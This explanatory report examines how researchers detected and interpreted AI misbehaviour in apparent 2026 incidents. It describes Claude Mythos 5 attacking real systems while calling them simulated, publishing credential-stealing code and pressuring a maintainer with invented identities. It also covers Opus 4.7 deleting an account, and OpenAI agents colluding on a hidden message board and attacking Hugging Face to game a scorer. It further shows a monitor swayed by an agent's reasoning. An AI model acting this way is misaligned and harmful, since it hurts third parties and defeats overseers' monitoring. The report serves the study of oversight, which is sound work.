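A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Bazzani and Mossing report about that rate for their test of fabrication. A test with a high AUC can still have this false-alarm rate. If 1% of honest transcripts score above every deceptive one and the other 99% score below every deceptive one, the AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one deceptive transcript also flags at least 1% of the honest ones.

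The company can run a second check on the 1,089 flagged transcripts. How much this helps depends on how accurate the check is and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Second check | Deceptive transcripts still flagged | Honest transcripts still flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, independent | 81 | 10 | 89% |
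| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 10%, independent | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Catches 90%, repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |

A mediocre independent check therefore helps more than an excellent one that shares the first check's errors. Every additional requirement also makes the company miss more deceptive transcripts. With the best check in the table, it misses 19 of the 100, compared with 10 when it uses the detector alone.

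The company can run both checks on ordinary traffic to look for shared errors, without knowing which transcripts are deceptive. If the two 90% checks are independent and deception is as rare as assumed, their flags should overlap on about 91 transcripts in 100,000. If they overlap on nearly 600, either the checks share many of their false alarms or deception is much more common than the company thought.

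## A real case: an agent that said the internet was simulated

In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a test that should have had no connection to the internet. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so there is no known cause to check an explanation against. Anthropic did have the transcript, the model's activations and the ability to rerun the model, and it changed its explanation after using all three.

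The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a system to retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompt gave Mythos 5 a fictional company to attack and stated that the model had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the model found credentials that let it reach the real internet. It then read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model decided to register the name itself and publish code that would steal that person's credentials. It succeeded after a long struggle to get an email account that PyPI would accept. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all of them run by security firms that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a firm's live database.

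In its reasoning, the model kept calling the environment a simulation. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July and described it as closer to an operational failure, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it should not have made such a strong claim based on what the model said it believed. If the July explanation were right, fixing the configuration would solve most of the problem, but otherwise the model might do similar things elsewhere.

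### What the model wrote

The model sometimes expressed doubt that the internet was simulated. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

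To find out whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each command's output to a fresh instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances labelled 79% of the outputs as real. In the original reasoning, the model clearly did so in three cases, or about 1%. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and took no position in 27%. (Three cases can't be 1% of the whole transcript, which runs to action 1,881, so the percentages seem to cover only some of the actions.)

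The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question, while the original model was only thinking aloud. But that explains little of the gap, because even when the original model took a position, it chose "real" less than 2% of the time.

The original model also had good reason to believe at first that it was in a simulation, since according to the prompt there was no internet access. Suppose it initially put the odds of a real internet at 1 to 99, and each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One output would raise the probability only from 1% to 2%, so the model could reasonably dismiss it. Seven independent outputs would raise the odds to 128 to 99, a probability of 56%. The outputs weren't fully independent, because a simulation good enough to fake one website could probably fake several. Still, a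 model weighing the evidence fairly should have become less sure of the simulation over time.

### What it answered when asked

Mythos 5 became more sure that the internet was simulated. Anthropic cut the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it said they might in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

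The rate also changed when the software shortened the conversation history to make room. It jumped from near zero to about 40% after the second shortening. An investigator who asked at only one point could have concluded that the model almost always saw the danger or that it never did.

When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans.

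This is the reader test for concealment, and the difference here was 14 percentage points. The effect isn't large, and even in private the model usually denied that it might be doing harm. A private note may also encourage a model to confess to anything. Researchers could check this by asking in the same way about a harm the model clearly isn't causing.

The model contradicted itself when asked follow-up questions. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the concession and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It had no new information about the target when it lowered the figure, and had learned only that its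 first answer made its actions hard to justify.

### What it did when the evidence changed

Anthropic tested whether the model's view of the internet affected its actions by editing the evidence and rerunning the model for five turns. The model's words and answers can't establish this. One rerun started at action 67, where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificate information, raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without these details.

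The model's remarks about whether the target was real had little to do with whether it went ahead, at least at this point. If it had held back whenever it wrote that the target might be real, all its out-of-scope actions in the unedited runs would have come from the 89% where it didn't write this, and it would have acted in about half of those. With the realistic details, only 12% of runs lacked such a remark, so the overall rate of out-of-scope actions should have fallen to about 6%, but it hardly changed. In one rerun, the model described PyPI as either real or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

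The model did change its behavior when the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line that said the host was on the public internet and was not an emulated service or a replica. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So whether the target was real made some difference to what the model did. The results fit a rule like "carry on as long as the target could still be simulated".

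The model's own recent activity also seems to have kept it going. The researchers inserted a user message reminding it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of runs. With one of its own turns after the reminder, it stopped in 55% of runs, and with three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reading of the evidence. But the reminder might also have had less effect because it was further back. Replacing the three turns with unrelated, harmless work would help separate the two explanations.

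All these reruns began from a transcript in which the model was already pursuing its task outside the intended environment, so they are better evidence about whether it would stop than about whether it would start doing so.

### What its activations contained

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that the model hadn't written down. The first was the template lens, which compares an activation with those that usually precede a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated without hedging, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference is small, and the model might have been unsure about something else, such as whether its next command would work.

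The second tool was an NLA, which describes activations in sentences. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a "this is real" signal in the NLA text. The researchers excluded cases where nearby text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, since that text could have produced the signal.

One published example shows why the signal is hard to interpret. The model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA text described "a real Stripe Checkout page". "Real" could mean that the network had registered a connection to the actual company, or only that a working checkout page had loaded instead of an error message. Running the same NLA on a model using a realistic but fake shop would show how often the NLA produces "real" in the second sense.

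Even a correct description would establish only that the information was present, not that the model used it when it decided what to do.

The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions consistently mentioned rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases could suggest bad faith, but Anthropic points out that the NLA may just have been describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

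Anthropic therefore considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and only a weak sign that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. NLAs can produce fabricated details, and the template lens scores single words without their context. The results from the two tools support the same conclusion, but they aren't independent because both tools read the same activations.

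### Why Anthropic settled on biased reasoning

In September, Anthropic attributed the incident to biased reasoning, its term for motivated reasoning, and to recklessness, which means continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

An honest mistake would explain why the model talked about a simulation and why it abandoned the original route when told flatly that the host was real. It wouldn't explain why the model acknowledged possible harm less often after it had seen most of the evidence than before, or why its actions changed so little when it wrote that the target might be real.

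There isn't much to support deliberate concealment beyond the fact that it would explain the private-note result. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and the model made no attempt to hide what it had done.

Motivated reasoning fits most of the results. The model read evidence fairly when it saw each piece on its own, but explained it away when it threatened the model's plan. The private-note result is the main exception, because a model that has convinced itself should give every reader the same account. The model could have been concealing something as well as reasoning with a bias, or the wording of the question could have produced the difference.

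The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on settling any of this. By its own first estimate, the model was taking a 5% risk of attacking a real third party. Across twenty independent cases with that risk, it would attack a real target once on average. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which a capture-the-flag exercise is unlikely to involve.

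Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd for this incident, since the July mistake came from believing the chain of thought and the edited reruns did the most to correct it. Among its results, Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as these reruns, because language models graded most of the results and a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides of a comparison similarly.

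### Two models with different mistakes

An internal research model with roughly the same capabilities as Mythos 5 made a similar error, but only after checking. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on what turned out to be the public internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real, concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system belonging to an unrelated third party. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

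Anthropic found a smaller bias here. Fresh instances read 66% of the evidence from the testing period as real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The evidence was also more mixed, since some replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage site was missing. When questioned, the model always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of answers it also concluded that the environment was real.

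The model's decision to stop may have been luck rather than good behaviour. When the researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 400 actions about 90% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, a model that failed to stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

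Evidence that the target was real did affect this model. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one cut the rate of standing down to zero, and inserting a statement into the model's reasoning that the target was real raised the rate to 100%. Instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty also had a large effect. With them, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Part of the danger therefore came from giving the model a task it could neither finish nor quit.

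NLA descriptions of the internal model's answers contained signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 cases where it said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This control makes random noise a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the benign reading. An answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only describes the text wouldn't mention one.

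Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user of a fictional company's chat application when it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company's website. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. It didn't think its target was simulated. When asked, it said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it was authorised to access the system in 75%. It usually assumed the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

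They then edited the transcript to see which of the two beliefs affected its actions.

| What the researchers added | Any action against the site | Scans, changes or attempts to bypass security |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

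Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference, but evidence about permission had a large effect. If the researchers had tested only evidence that the company was real, as the Mythos 5 case would have suggested, they might have concluded that no evidence could restrain the model.

### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

In a second incident, during a July test by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on the software site GitHub. It also invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attempt failed. The incident contradicts a natural prediction from the PyPI experiments, that clearly telling the model that its target is real will stop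 it.

UK AISI later reran the model and told it plainly that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, the attack rate didn't fall. The model often acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and continued. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

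Belief in a simulation therefore explains at most part of this model's behaviour. The two incidents differ in several ways, including the attack, the wording of the warnings and the points from which researchers reran the model, so it is unclear why a plain statement worked in one and not the other. But a company couldn't safely rely on telling Mythos 5 that its targets are real.

Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described something about the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. These exercises are limited evidence about bias because the models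 were right that the situation was fake.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the habit in training and found no single cause. Many training tasks use mock websites, so a model that assumes its environment is simulated will usually be right in those tasks. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying its environment was simulated, but this became less common as training went on.

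A better clue comes from an experiment with extra training tasks that reward the model for accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, when its average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and trained it with more of these tasks. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

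### A monitor that believed the agent

Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident. In this system, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews the transcript first. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

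Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case, though. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Given only the commands and results, the monitor flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the two runs disagree.

### METR and the Hugging Face attack

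In another incident in July 2026, outside investigators had fewer read-outs. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

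There are two accounts of the motive. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, drawing on OpenAI's report, describes agents that tried to find the solutions online instead of solving the tasks. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed the motive as an attempt to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents' actions favour METR's account. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept such cheats. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to continue. Both accounts are still versions of reward hacking, since an agent would want to understand the scorer to get a better score.

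METR's team could use the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of the activity, so the team couldn't question it, rerun it with edited evidence or take new readings of its activations. The team therefore couldn't run experiments like those that changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.

noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, but Mint reports that the agents' attempts at deception didn't affect the final logs that human reviewers saw.

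There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called its analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed the model. Anthropic's monitor had failed in a similar way. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting they might not have detected any. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack.

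METR has since agreed to investigate the Claude incidents too. Anthropic promised it an initial eight weeks of access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is also separate from the investigation.

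Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's account of what the model did and wrote. Outsiders would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the edited reruns, and Anthropic restricts that access to selected partners. They would also need the model's activations to check the NLA results.
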